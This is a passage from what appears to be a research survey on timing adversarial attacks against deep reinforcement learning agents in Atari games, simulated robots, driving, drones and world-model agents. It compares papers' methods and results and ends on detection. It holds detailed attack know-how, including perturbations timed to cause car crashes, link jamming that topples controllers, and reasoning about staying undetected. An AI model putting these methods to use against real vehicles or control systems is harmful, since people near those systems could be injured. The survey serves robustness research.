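They tested the attack from ten starting points spread over an episode. At each, they saved the game, took *H* random actions, and used the resulting screen as the target. They then restored the game and tried to steer the victim to that target. An attempt succeeded if the straight-line distance between the pixel values of the final screen and the target was small enough.

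The success rate was above 70% for targets within 40 steps in Ms. Pac-Man, Pong and Qbert. The attack was less successful in Seaquest and Chopper Command. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the many randomly moving enemies in both games, which made the video predictions less accurate. Even a perfect model couldn't fully solve this, because the attacker can't know where a randomly moving enemy will go.

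These figures measure control over the victim, not damage to its return, since random actions often lead to harmless states. Pixel distance also gives little weight to small objects, so two images may count as close even though the ball in Pong is in a different place. Over a few steps, the victim might also end up close to the target without being attacked. Comparing these figures with how often that happens would show how much the attacker contributed.

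The enchanting attack also perturbs every observation on the way to the target. An attacker who can perturb only a few observations might do better by letting the victim approach danger under its own policy and intervening only at the end, as in the critical point attack.

### Predicting a victim from its past behaviour

Both of these attacks use the victim's network to calculate perturbations. In *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (2019), Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues assumed that the attacker can only watch the victim play and doesn't know the network, the training method or the training environment. They recorded 500 episodes and trained a sequence-to-sequence model, a type of network common in machine translation, to predict the victim's actions from its recent observations and actions. The table shows how often the model correctly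 predicted the actions of DQN agents. In Cartpole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart.

| Game | Next action | Next ten actions |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 93% | 83% |
| Space Invaders | 86% | 82% |
| Pong | 97% | 97% |

Zhao and colleagues then used the model as a substitute for the victim and calculated perturbations on it. Because the model predicts later actions from the current observation, an attacker can look for a change to one frame that alters an action several steps later. They call this a "time-bomb" attack. In their example, an attacker wants a truck carrying explosive fuel to crash five seconds later, so that there is time to get away.

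Each experiment altered a single frame and tested whether the victim's action changed after a given delay. The substitute had learned from a DQN agent, and the victims were A2C and Rainbow agents (Rainbow is an extension of DQN). The attack worked better against A2C than Rainbow, and better in Space Invaders than in Pong. However, the main tests allowed large perturbations, with pixel changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, over 40 times the limit of 0.007 in Lin and colleagues' experiments. Success rates were consistently above 70% only when the limit was above 0.7, and changes that large would be easy to see.

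A changed action may be harmless. The perturbation sends the victim along a different path, where it may act differently simply because its situation is different. Zhao and colleagues note that the different path often does little harm to the score. To time a harmful mistake, the attacker would need to predict both the later action and its consequences.

The other main finding challenges a lot of work on attacks: when the goal was to lower the score, perturbations calculated on the substitute did only slightly better than random Gaussian noise of the same size. In Cartpole, they changed the victim's action more often than noise did but didn't do much more damage, possibly because many of the extra mistakes came at moments when they didn't matter.

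The result also depends on the victim. In Pong, perturbations with an $L_2$ size of 0.8 made the agent fail, which is about 0.01 per pixel if spread evenly over an image of 84 × 84 pixels. Noise of about this size had little effect in Kos and Song's experiments, so the two Pong agents probably differed in how well they tolerated noise. Zhao and colleagues recommend random noise as the baseline for every attack on an agent's score.

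### The costs of looking ahead

Prediction errors build up because each predicted state is the input for the next prediction. Suppose that, for a fixed sequence of actions, the model adds an error of at most *e* at each step, and the environment multiplies any existing error by at most *g*. After *M* steps, the error is at most

$$e\,(1 + g + g^2 + \dots + g^{M-1})$$

With *g* = 1.2, this limit is 3.6*e* after three steps, 26*e* after ten and more than 7,300*e* after 40. If *g* is below 1, the limit never exceeds *e*/(1 − *g*). Looking two or three steps ahead is therefore much safer than planning 40 steps ahead, especially in an unstable system. Replanning at each step, as in the enchanting attack, corrects earlier errors but doesn't make the next long prediction more accurate.

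Attackers need more accurate predictions in some tasks than in others. *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively* (2022) describes an attack that uses a learned model of the environment against teams of cooperating agents. In a task where several agents control a four-legged robot, a model trained for one pass over 200,000 samples worked about as well as one trained for 100 passes over a million samples. An attacker may only need to know which of two actions is worse, and a rough model can get that right.

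*Online Evasion Attacks on Recurrent Models* (2022) tested predictive attacks on networks that process a stream of inputs and remember earlier ones. An attack that predicted future inputs was 138% as successful as one that considered only the present. Looking further ahead helped as long as the predictions remained accurate. But an attack that treated future inputs as independent random draws was, on average, 93% as successful as the predictive one. Most of the benefit therefore came from modelling how the victim's memory would carry the perturbation forward, rather than from forecasting the inputs precisely.

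A model can also be accurate in testing but fail during an attack. Zhao and colleagues found that their attacks became less effective once they had begun, probably because the victim entered states that the substitute had never seen. Data collected from a skilled victim contains few of the mistakes an attacker wants to cause. The critical point attack partly avoids this problem because its data came from the victim's training, which presumably included a lot of poor play. *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively* collected data with random actions for a similar reason.

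The danger function is harder to replace. Jianwen Sun and colleagues tried using predicted reward instead, but the predictions became inaccurate further into the future. Distance from the centre of the road is a reasonable measure of danger for a racing car, but it would miss a collision with a pedestrian in the correct lane. The paper therefore also proposes training a second agent to choose the attacks without a danger function.

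The number of possible attacks also grows exponentially with *N*. With six actions, there are 36 sequences of two actions and about 60 million of ten. With 200 steering angles, there are 8 million sequences of three. The critical point attack is practical in these experiments because one or two forced actions are enough. Sampling makes longer plans possible, but the attacker may miss the best one. Five rounds of 2,000 sequences require 10,000 predictions, while six actions allow about $10^{31}$ sequences of 40.

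### Recent work with learned models

*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest recent example of using prediction to time attacks. It tests attacks on teams of agents in StarCraft II battles. Each attack first forces a bad action on one agent, then forces bad actions on the teammates most likely to help it during the next three steps. The attacker changes the agents' actions directly rather than their observations, but an observation attack could use the same method for choosing when to begin.

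A Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, predicts future states and observations. From these, the attacker estimates how much the team's Q-value would fall over the four steps of an attack, for each of the next 20 possible starting times. If $d_t$ is the predicted fall from starting now and τ is a temperature, the probability of starting now is

$$P_t = \frac{e^{d_t/\tau}}{\sum_{j=0}^{19} e^{d_{t+j}/\tau}}$$

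This probability is 5% if all 20 starting times look equally good, and it approaches 1 when attacking now looks much better than waiting. The critical point attack accepts any opportunity above its threshold, whereas this rule compares the present opportunity with later ones, as an attacker with a limited budget should.

Averaged over six battle scenarios, the attack cut an undefended team's win rate from 98.7% to 39.4%. Win rates under attack ranged from 10.4% to 84.4%. Random attacks left the average at 78.6%, but their agents and actions were also chosen at random, so that comparison doesn't isolate timing. Lee, Hwang and colleagues therefore ran another test in two scenarios, replacing only the planned starting times with random ones and keeping the number of attacks the same. The planned times did more damage in both. To avoid planning at every step, they also trained a separate network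 to estimate the fall in Q-value directly.

Other recent attacks use learned models to decide how to perturb an observation rather than when to do it. The attack in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) learns from recorded demonstrations to predict the next observation, then calculates a new perturbation at every control step. A Transformer used by He and colleagues looks back over earlier states and perturbations, and also produces a perturbation at every step. It took 1.6 milliseconds per perturbation in Pong, so a sequence model can be fast enough to use during play if it doesn't have to search possible futures.

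*WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) targets agents that have learned models of their environment, known as world models. It searches automatically for the type of attack and the settings that do the most damage. Against DreamerV3, an agent that learns by imagining future outcomes, it roughly doubled the normalised loss of reward in Atari games compared with the baselines, from 0.497 to 1.034. The search doesn't use the victim's world model to pick critical moments. A white-box attacker could try this, since the victim already contains a prediction model, which the critical point attacker had to train from millions of frames.

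## Critical moments learned by a second agent

An attacker can also train a second agent to learn by trial and error when to strike. This agent interferes with the victim at some steps and earns reward when the victim does badly. Because the victim is fixed, the second agent can treat it as part of the environment and learn with an ordinary algorithm such as PPO. Unlike the critical point attack, this method doesn't require anyone to write a danger function.

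### The antagonist attack

*Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* introduced this design alongside the critical point attack and called the second agent the antagonist. At each step, the antagonist receives the same observation as the victim and outputs a number $p_t$ and a target action $a'_t$. If $p_t$ is above 0.5, the attacker computes a Carlini-Wagner perturbation that should make the victim choose $a'_t$. Otherwise the victim receives the true observation. The victim then acts, and the antagonist's reward is the victim's with the sign reversed:

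$$r^{adv}_t = -r_t$$

A counter records how many attacks the antagonist has made in the episode. Once the counter reaches the budget, the attacker ignores $p_t$ until the next episode.

The antagonist learns from all the rewards that follow an attack, so it can discover attacks that work only in combination. In the paddle game, an attack at step 19 would earn credit for the miss that the attack at step 20 completes. But the antagonist must first find the pair by chance, and attacking at two random steps would find it in one episode out of 190. In a 1,000-step game with a single winning pair, the chance would be one in 499,500 per episode, and until the antagonist finds the pair, the reward doesn't indicate which steps to attack.

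Jianwen Sun and colleagues trained separate antagonists for budgets of one to five attacks and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. The table shows how many attacks it took to break each victim. The Atari victims used A3C and the simulated robots used PPO.

| Task | What the victim does | Attacked steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | hits a ball past an opponent | 3 |
| Breakout | bounces a ball to break bricks | 3 |
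| InvertedPendulum | balances a pole on a cart | 2 |
| Hopper | hops on one leg | 1 |
| Walker2d | walks on two legs | 3 |
| HalfCheetah | runs on two legs | 5 |

The Atari figures again cover one "life cycle", probably a single lost point or life. They fall between the two steps of the critical point attack and the five or six of the preference-gap rule. Jianwen Sun and colleagues attribute the extra step to the antagonist's lack of knowledge about the game. The robot results are harder to interpret because they aren't compared with attacks at random steps. A hopping robot might fall after one bad action at almost any moment, in which case the antagonist had little to learn about timing.

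### Learning from rare attacks

A small attack budget makes the antagonist difficult to train. On most steps it doesn't attack, so its choice of target action has no effect, but those steps still enter the training data. After its last attack, none of its outputs have any effect.

Mo, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning With Decoupled Adversarial Policy*, addressed this by separating the decision to attack from the choice of action. They also cut and padded the recorded episodes to reduce the effect of the many steps without an attack. Their attacker doesn't have to compute anything new during play because it takes its perturbations from a database built in advance. Each perturbation should cause a given action whatever the victim observes. Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, object that such universal perturbations are hard to design for driving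 agents, which have continuous actions and complex observations.

The antagonist also has no access to the counter, although the best decision can depend on how many attacks remain. Suppose an attacker has two attacks. An early opening appears in half of all episodes, and the victim loses 5 points if attacked then. A middle opening always appears, and the victim loses 1 point if attacked then. A late opening appears in half of all episodes, and the victim loses 3 points if attacked then. If the attacker has already used the early opening, it should skip the middle one, because saving the last attack for the late opening is worth 1.5 points on average. If the early opening never came, the attacker should use the middle one, since it will still have an attack left for the late one.

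An antagonist that observes only the current state can't distinguish these cases. Its best policy is to always attack at the middle opening, which lowers the victim's score by 4.25 points on average, while an attacker that also observes the count can lower it by 4.5. The difference is small here, but it would grow if using the last attack at the middle opening meant giving up more damage elsewhere.

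Fan and colleagues, from the same group as *Sharpening the Spear*, therefore gave their attacker the number of attacks left and the victim's next action as inputs. The victims controlled the speed of a simulated car turning left across traffic at a junction without signals, in episodes of at most 30 steps.

They also changed the attacker's reward to 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, because the victims earned reward for driving fast and an attacker with the reversed reward might learn to slow the car down instead of crashing it. The results support this concern. Under FGSM perturbations aimed at random actions, the PPO driver's average return was 16.9 and it crashed in 46% of episodes. Under the learned timed attack, its average return was only slightly lower, at 15.7, but it crashed in 96% of episodes.

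The next table gives collision rates over 100 episodes for attacks using PGD (projected gradient descent), which repeats FGSM-like steps while keeping the total change within the bound. TD3 is a successor to DDPG, and FNI-RL is a training method for safe driving. The learned every-step attacker chose its target actions the same way the timed one did.

| Victim | No attack | Random actions, every step | Learned, every step | Learned, timed | Timed attacks per episode |
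|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10% | 39% | 95% | 96% | 2.7 |
| SAC | 0% | 39% | 79% | 98% | 3.4 |
| TD3 | 20% | 73% | 99% | 90% | 2.1 |
| FNI-RL | 2% | 38% | 97% | 89% | 3.0 |

The every-step attack perturbed 17 to 23 observations per episode, so the timed attack caused a similar number of crashes with about a sixth of the perturbations. With FGSM, the timed attack caused crashes in 88% to 96% of episodes and the every-step attack in 94% to 100%.

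In light traffic the timed attacker did worse, with collision rates between 64% and 84% across the victims and both perturbation methods, because there were fewer cars to hit and timing the attack could not change that.

The attacker used about three attacks on average, whether Fan and colleagues trained it with a budget of five or ten. They interpret this as efficiency, but their training procedure may have contributed. It ends an episode as soon as the attacker uses its last attack. This removes the useless steps that follow, but the attacker also gets no reward if the crash comes a step or two later, so it has an incentive to keep one attack in reserve.

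### Why fewer perturbations can do more damage

In the SAC row, three or four perturbations caused more crashes than 23. The Tentative Frame Attack by Qiaoben et al. is the timed attack, mentioned in the section on the timing problem, that outdid an every-step attack. It keeps the method for computing perturbations fixed and trains only a switch that turns it on or off at each step.

The proof that a larger budget never hurts the best attacker doesn't rule this out, because an every-step attack with a fixed method can't choose to change nothing. Let $\phi(s)$ be the altered observation that the method produces in state *s*, and let $q_t(s,o)$ be the expected return when the victim observes *o*, as in the section on the timing problem but without a limit on the number of attacks. The best switch achieves

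$$W_t(s) = \min\{\,q_t(s,s),\; q_t(s,\phi(s))\,\}$$

The every-step attack always takes the second value, even when the first is lower. The best switch is therefore at least as harmful, and it is more harmful if, at some step the victim reaches, leaving the victim alone leads to a worse outcome for it than attacking would.

*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in a grid world where the victim earns 1 at one exit and −1 at another. The routes to both exits pass through the same cell, where the victim has to move right. An attack that pushes the victim away from its preferred action in every cell also discourages it from moving right there, so the attack sometimes keeps the victim from reaching the bad exit.

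In a simplified version, the victim walks through a corridor to a junction, where the correct turn earns a reward of 1 and the wrong turn earns −1. An attack in the corridor sends the victim to a dead end, where it earns 0, so attacking at every step lowers its return from 1 to 0. A switch that stays off in the corridor and turns on at the junction causes the wrong turn, which lowers the return to −1 with a single attack.

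An attack in the corridor lowers the victim's score by 1 point if the victim behaves as usual afterwards. But if the attacker is going to strike at the junction anyway, diverting the victim beforehand raises the victim's score by 1 point. An attacker using a one-step measure of harm, even an exact one, would still attack in the corridor. The switch has to learn from whole episodes that it should wait.

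Qiaoben and colleagues also show that switching a fixed attack method on and off can't always produce the worst outcome, because the method may cause only one wrong action in a given state when the worst outcome requires another. Their own attack first trains a "deceptive policy" that seeks the lowest return in the environment, then perturbs the victim's observations to make the victim imitate this policy. In the corridor, the deceptive policy would walk towards the junction just as the victim does. An attacker that can choose its target action this way can attack at every step without undermining its own goal.

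That makes the SAC result more puzzling, because the every-step attacker in that experiment did choose its target actions. It could have matched the timed attack by targeting the action the victim would have taken anyway whenever an attack wasn't useful. The every-step attacker caused crashes in 94% of episodes with FGSM but only 79% with PGD, which is usually the stronger method, so the PGD attacker most likely trained poorly. An every-step attacker has to learn a suitable target for every step, which may be harder than learning a few good attacks.

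### Attackers that learn only part of the attack

Some attackers learn which action to force but use a rule to decide when. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ATS-O2A*, attack when the following score passes a threshold:

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}(\pi_{max} - \pi_{min}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\pi_{max} - \bar{\pi})$$

Here $\pi_{max}$, $\pi_{min}$ and $\bar{\pi}$ are the highest, lowest and average action probabilities. The second term is meant to take all the actions into account, but the probabilities of *m* actions always average 1/*m*, so the term only gives extra weight to the highest probability. The score therefore remains close to the ordinary preference gap. A network trained on the reversed reward then chooses which action to force the agent to take.

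In Li and colleagues' method, the attacker tries both the victim's own action and the forced one before attacking, and cancels the attack if the victim's next action would be the same in either case. This requires a simulator that the attacker can rewind. The check can also cancel a harmful attack. In Pong, the victim might move its paddle up next whether it has just hit the ball or just missed it, even though a miss loses the point.

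The experiments covered DQN and A2C agents in five Atari games. With FGSM perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel, this attack's lowest return was below that of the preference-gap rule in five of the ten agent-game pairs, equal in two and higher in three. In Breakout, even attacks spread uniformly over the episode reduced the return to zero, so timing can make little difference with perturbations of this size.

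Li and colleagues also scored the attacks on an index that combines lost reward, the attack rate and how often the perturbations succeeded. Three perturbation methods and five games gave 15 comparisons between the preference-gap rule and uniformly distributed attacks for each type of victim. The preference-gap rule scored higher in 11 of them against DQN agents, but lower in 13 against A2C agents. One possible reason is that A2C's confident choices are harder to overturn, as the objection discussed earlier implies. The index can't confirm this because it doesn't separate how often the perturbations succeeded from how much reward was lost.

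*Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, trains the attacker itself with reinforcement learning, accounting for both damage and stealth.

In the Advantage-based Temporal Attack, He and colleagues train a Transformer to perturb every observation rather than choose which steps to attack. "Temporal" refers to how each perturbation builds on the earlier ones. In Breakout, the attack reduced the returns of four victims to between 6 and 8, compared with 34 to 41 for FGSM at every step. The gain comes from coordinating the perturbations, which an attacker could in principle combine with a learned switch that decides when to attack.

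### An opponent that targets critical states

Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, apply learned timing to an attacker that never alters the victim's observations. The attacker, ARCS, is another player in the same environment, such as an opposing wrestler or a nearby car, and affects the victim only through its own behaviour. The language model GPT-4o writes candidate reward functions for training the attacker and revises them based on the results.

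A separate network then learns which of the victim's states are critical. In each state, it either leaves the victim's action alone or replaces it with a random one. It learns to lower the victim's return as much as possible while keeping the number of replacements between two limits. Finally, the opponent receives extra reward near these critical states when small changes in what the victim sees cause large changes in how the victim acts.

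To check the selection of states, Jiang and colleagues replaced the victim's actions either at the chosen states or at the same number of random ones. The table shows how often the victim failed in each case.

| Environment | No interference | Random states | Critical states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo wrestling | 65% | 68% | 88% |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 52% | 57% | 79% |
| Kick-and-Defend | 48% | 51% | 83% |
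| Highway merge | 43% | 47% | 72% |
| Highway exit | 39% | 45% | 70% |
| Highway cut-in | 41% | 46% | 68% |

Intervening in random states raised the failure rate by about 4 percentage points on average, while intervening in critical states raised it by about 29. This is some of the clearest evidence that learned timing matters, because both conditions used the same number of interventions and the same type of action. However, the critical states may have come in consecutive runs, as in Kos and Song's Pong experiments. Fan and colleagues' experiments on driving agents changed the timing and the forced action together, so they can't separate the effects of the two.

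The benefit to the opponent itself was smaller. Training on the critical states raised ARCS's success rate by 3 to 7 percentage points. This compares the opponent before and after the additional training, so some of the gain could come from the extra practice. An opponent also has less control over when it attacks than someone who can alter an image, because it first has to get into position.

### What learning costs, and whether a schedule transfers

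Learning a schedule can take a lot of training, though using it takes little computation. Jianwen Sun and colleagues trained each antagonist on the robot tasks for 8 million frames. If each frame is one step, which they give as about 4 milliseconds, that is nearly nine hours of continuous movement. Training one antagonist for each budget from one to five takes 40 million frames per task.

Fan and colleagues' attacker needed far less training, 12,000 steps, the same number as the victims. Episodes last at most 30 steps, so this is still at least 400 left turns, many of them ending in a crash. An attacker couldn't practise on someone's real car without the owner noticing, so it would need a simulator and either the victim agent or a good copy of it. FGSM and PGD also require gradients, which have to come from the victim's network or a substitute, although Fan and colleagues describe their attacker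 as having no knowledge of that network.

An attacker may need much less training than its victim. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), opponents learned to beat fixed victims in simulated robot games with less than 3% as many training steps as the victims. These opponents acted in the same environment and altered no observations, so the figure doesn't directly apply to a learned switch. Li and colleagues expect training to be harder when the victim has a complex range of states and actions, even though their attacker learns only which action to force.

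A schedule that worked on many victims would spread this effort across them, but there is little evidence that schedules transfer this way. Fan and colleagues trained each attacker against the victim it would attack, and the antagonist experiments didn't move an antagonist from one victim to another. In Breakout, an attack that He and colleagues transferred from a substitute network still reduced returns from over 350 to between 20 and 28. Their attacker perturbs every observation, so this result shows that learned perturbations can transfer but doesn't show whether learned timing can.

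Whether an attack schedule transfers between agents probably depends on what makes a moment critical. In Pong, the ball's approach creates the critical moment for every victim, so a schedule learned against one agent might work reasonably well against another. But two walking robots can have quite different gaits, so a step at which one is off balance may be safe for the other.

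## When exact timing matters less: short continuous attacks, unstable systems and agents with memory

An attacker who follows a learned schedule must be able to interfere at any step the schedule picks. Krish and Rahmati (2025), in *Understanding Minimal-Time Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, object that this is often unrealistic. Malicious software inside a car's camera could interfere at any time, but someone aiming a jamming device at a passing car has a few seconds. Krish and Rahmati therefore limit their attacker to a short run of consecutive steps, so the only timing decision is when to start.

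### One short window instead of scattered strikes

Krish and Rahmati's attack, SequΛ, borrows ideas from attacks on critical moments but perturbs the observations in a single brief window. They tested it on simulated robots with continuous observations and actions, and report that it was as effective as attacks on non-consecutive steps. They also found cases where attacking isolated key moments didn't do enough damage. In the paddle game, for example, an attacker must strike twice in a row to cause a miss.

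A window of consecutive attacks is much easier to plan than scattered attacks. A 1,000-step episode has only 991 windows of ten steps, a tiny fraction of the ways to scatter ten attacks. With a simulator and a fixed method for computing perturbations, the attacker could try every window. Running one episode per window would take about a million steps, compared with the 8 million frames that Jianwen Sun and colleagues used to train each antagonist on the robot tasks. Games that involve chance would need several episodes per window.

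The similarity of consecutive steps can also reduce the computation needed to generate perturbations. Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022) exploit this in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and it is why Kos and Song's reused perturbations worked in Pong.

The best scattered attack must still do at least as much damage as the best window with the same budget, because a scattered attacker can choose consecutive steps. If the two do equal damage, either consecutive steps are close to the best choice in those tasks, or the scattered attacks tested were not close to the best possible. Both explanations are plausible for robots. A walking robot that can recover from an attack on one step may fall after several in a row, and a fall can lose it the reward from the rest of the episode.

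Pong is much less suited to a short continuous attack, because the misses needed for a complete defeat would come roughly 60 frames apart in episodes as long as Kos and Song's. An attack on ten consecutive steps would probably make the victim lose one point, while the same ten perturbations spread over several rallies might make it lose several.

The attacker still chooses the step at which the window starts, so a successful attack does not show that timing is irrelevant. Comparing the attack with randomly placed windows of the same length would measure how much that choice contributes.

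### Systems that fall without constant correction

*Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case in which an attacker gains nothing by waiting. The attacker jams the link between a controller and its motors, so no new command arrives and the motors keep applying the last one. Because the attack doesn't perturb observations, it provides indirect evidence about timed attacks in the usual sense.

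The attacker was a DQN agent that could let a command through or block the link for one to eight ticks of 0.04 or 0.05 seconds each. It attacked three simulated machines: a pendulum balanced upright, a pole on a moving cart (CartPole), and a quadrotor drone moving in a vertical plane. Each machine had four controllers, and the attacker trained against one at a time. One controller, a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), used a fixed formula to compute a correction from the machine's deviation and sent it at every tick. The other three were reinforcement-learning agents that chose each command and how long to wait before sending the next.

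Haroon and colleagues first worked out how far a jammer could push such a machine. Let *V* be a weighted squared distance from balance, starting at $V_0$. One jammed tick multiplies the distance by at most *G*, which depends on the machine. During an unjammed interval of length $\tau_j$, the controller shrinks *V* at a guaranteed rate λ. After *N* jammed ticks and *M* unjammed intervals,

$$V_T \;\le\; V_0\, G^{2N} \prod_{j=1}^{M} e^{-\lambda \tau_j}$$

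Every unjammed interval multiplies the right side by a number below 1, so for a fixed *N* the limit is highest when the attacker starts immediately and never pauses. Suppose each jammed tick increases the deviation by 20% and each unjammed tick reduces it by 10%. Ten jammed ticks in a row multiply the deviation by 6.2, but only by 2.4 if there is one unjammed tick between consecutive jammed ticks.

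This is an upper limit on the damage, and it implies that no jammer can crash the linear model with fewer than 9 ticks of jamming on the pendulum, 3 on the CartPole or 5 on the quadrotor. In the full simulation, a single block starting at the first tick had to last 30 ticks to crash 95% of episodes on the first two machines, and 80 ticks were not enough on the quadrotor. The formula also leaves out the direction in which the machine moves, which the quadrotor results suggest matters.

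The table shows results against the LQR controller. The greedy attacker jammed for eight ticks whenever a one-tick simulation predicted that jamming would increase *V*. Jamming times are averages over episodes that ended in a crash.

| Machine | Learned attacker: crashes | Learned attacker: jamming time | Greedy attacker: crashes | Greedy attacker: jamming time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 100% | 1.14 s | 87% | 1.08 s |
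| CartPole | 100% | 0.88 s | 95% | 0.89 s |
| Quadrotor | 100% | 0.76 s | 58% | 2.07 s |

On the pendulum and CartPole, the learned attacker jammed in one continuous block from the first tick of every episode. Training made it more reliable than the greedy attacker, but it did not need fewer ticks. To crash 95% of episodes, it needed 34 and 35 ticks on the two tasks, slightly more than the 30 needed by a simple hand-programmed block. Gaps in the attack let the controller recover, so regular four-tick bursts crashed the pendulum in only 3% of episodes and never crashed CartPole.

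On the quadrotor, the greedy attacker also jammed immediately and continuously, but 42% of episodes survived. The learned attacker typically waited one tick, split its jamming into an average of 1.79 blocks, and crashed the drone in every episode with about a third of the jamming time. *V* was 13% lower when it struck than at the start, so it wasn't waiting for the drone to become vulnerable. Haroon and colleagues point out that the quadrotor can fail in three ways, by tilting too far or by drifting too far sideways or vertically, which gives an attacker more to gain from arranging the blocks. Even so, the learned attacker jammed 91% of the ticks before the crash, rather than a few well-chosen ones.

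Waiting did help the attacker against the learned controllers on CartPole. One of these controllers sent a command only every 0.32 seconds on average, compared with every 0.04 seconds for LQR. In a typical episode, the attacker waited about 0.24 seconds while the pole drifted, then jammed continuously for about 0.32 seconds until it fell. The greedy attacker needed 0.64 seconds of jamming. The physical system was the same as before, so the controller created the opportunity.

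However, against two of the three learned controllers on the quadrotor, regular bursts needed only about half as much jamming as the learned attacker. Haroon and colleagues suggest that the bursts happened to line up with the controllers' updates, and that the reward they gave the attacker encouraged it to jam near balance even when this was wasteful.

The attacker also did not need precise knowledge of the victim's state in the one case the researchers tested, the quadrotor with the controller that updated least often. They retrained the attacker with noise in its measurements, and the highest noise level exceeded the drone's typical starting deviations. The attacker still crashed the drone in every episode, jamming for an average of 0.63 seconds, compared with 0.65 without noise.

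These numbers don't apply directly to observation attacks, because a perturbation can cause a new and much worse command, while a jammer can only prolong an old one. The antagonist in the previous section needed two perturbed observations to topple a PPO agent's pole, whereas jamming the LQR controller on CartPole took about 22 ticks. The simulators and controllers differ, but a stronger kind of interference could plausibly shorten the block to a few steps. Pausing the attack should still make it less effective, as long as the victim uses unattacked steps to correct its course.

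### Errors in an agent's memory

An agent with memory might be easier to attack at scattered steps, because one altered image could mislead it long afterwards. *ARB4WM* tests this on Dreamer-type agents, which combine each new image with an internal summary of what came before. Each summary feeds into the next, so an error can persist even when later images are accurate.

The timing experiments covered four simulated control tasks. The attacker perturbed every frame, one half of the episode, or every second, fourth or sixth frame. The table gives results for two of the four agents, R2-Dreamer and Dreamer-InfoNCE. Each score is the average return over perturbation bounds from 0 to 0.12, where 1 is a perfect return. "Attack" is this report's average of the scores for five kinds of calculated perturbation. "Noise" is the score for random perturbation on the same schedule.

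| Frames perturbed | R2-Dreamer: attack | R2-Dreamer: noise | Dreamer-InfoNCE: attack | Dreamer-InfoNCE: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| First half | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Second half | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Every 2nd | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Every 4th | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Every 6th | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Perturbing every second frame did about half the damage of perturbing every frame, with damage measured as the difference between attack and noise. Perturbing every fourth frame did 5% of the full damage for R2-Dreamer and 12% for Dreamer-InfoNCE, less than the roughly 25% expected if each perturbed frame did equal harm. Three accurate frames in a row were evidently enough for these agents to correct most of the error.

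One of the five attacks was designed to push the agent's internal summary as far as possible from its correct value. Against R2-Dreamer, this attack lowered the score to 0.54 when it altered every frame. When it altered only every fourth frame, the score was 0.953, practically the same as the 0.954 under noise. In these tasks, an error carried forward in memory faded quickly unless the attacker kept renewing it.

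Attacks on the first half of the episode did more damage than attacks on the second half, although both altered the same number of frames. *ARB4WM* attributes this to early errors that remain in the agent's memory. A simpler explanation is that a robot that falls early has more time to lose reward, whether or not the agent has memory, and the experiment included no memoryless agent for comparison. Resetting the agent's memory at the halfway point, while leaving the robot where it was, would help separate the two explanations, because a recovery in the return would point to memory as the cause.

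Perturbing every fourth or sixth frame had only mild effects, but a timed attack with equally few perturbations might still be damaging, since most perturbations on a fixed schedule may fall on harmless frames. Stronger perturbations might also do more damage. Guo and colleagues warn that weak, manually tuned attacks can make agents with world models look more robust than they are.

### The conditions under which timing matters

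A small invented system shows how these cases are related. Each attack adds 1 to the victim's error. Every later step multiplies the existing error by *g* before any new attack adds to it. The victim fails once its error exceeds 1.7.

| *g* | What happens to an error | Smallest successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | It halves at each step | Three consecutive steps (error 1, then 1.5, then 1.75) |
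| 1 | It stays the same | Any two steps |
| 1.2 | It grows by 20% per step | Any one step, if at least three more follow |

When errors fade, the attacks must be close together, but they can start at any step. When errors persist, the spacing doesn't matter either. When errors grow by themselves, one early attack is enough. Exact timing is unimportant in all three cases because no step is more dangerous than another.

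Suppose an attack at one particular step adds 2 instead of 1. With *g* = 0.5, an attacker who knows that step needs one attack instead of three. With *g* = 1, the attacker needs one fewer attack. With *g* = 1.2, knowing the step doesn't reduce the number of attacks, because one attack already works at almost any step. Timing matters most when decisive steps are rare and the victim recovers from single errors at other steps. It matters less when errors accumulate, or when the system is so unstable that a short attack succeeds from almost any starting point.

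Timing should therefore matter a lot in Pong, and in driving on a straight road with an occasional sharp corner. It should matter little for the pendulum and CartPole under LQR control, because they start near balance, every moment offers roughly the same opportunity, and a delay only gives the controller time to reduce the deviation. The Dreamer agents recovered well between widely spaced perturbations, so they are a promising target for a timed attack if their tasks contain decisive steps, but the fixed schedules in *ARB4WM* can't show whether they do.

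Knowing the task isn't always enough to tell which case applies, because on CartPole the value of waiting depended on the controller.

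## Are timed attacks harder to detect?

The usual argument for timed attacks is that altering fewer observations helps an attacker stay unnoticed, even where exact timing adds little damage. Lin and colleagues limited the number of attacked steps partly to avoid detection, and *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* claims stealth in its title. Both support the claim with counts of attacked steps rather than tests against a detector. Whether attacking fewer steps helps depends on how good the detector is, how often it raises false alarms and how quickly it reacts.

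### The arithmetic of detection

Suppose a detector checks each observation separately and catches an altered one with probability *p*. If the checks are independent, the chance of catching at least one of *k* altered observations is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

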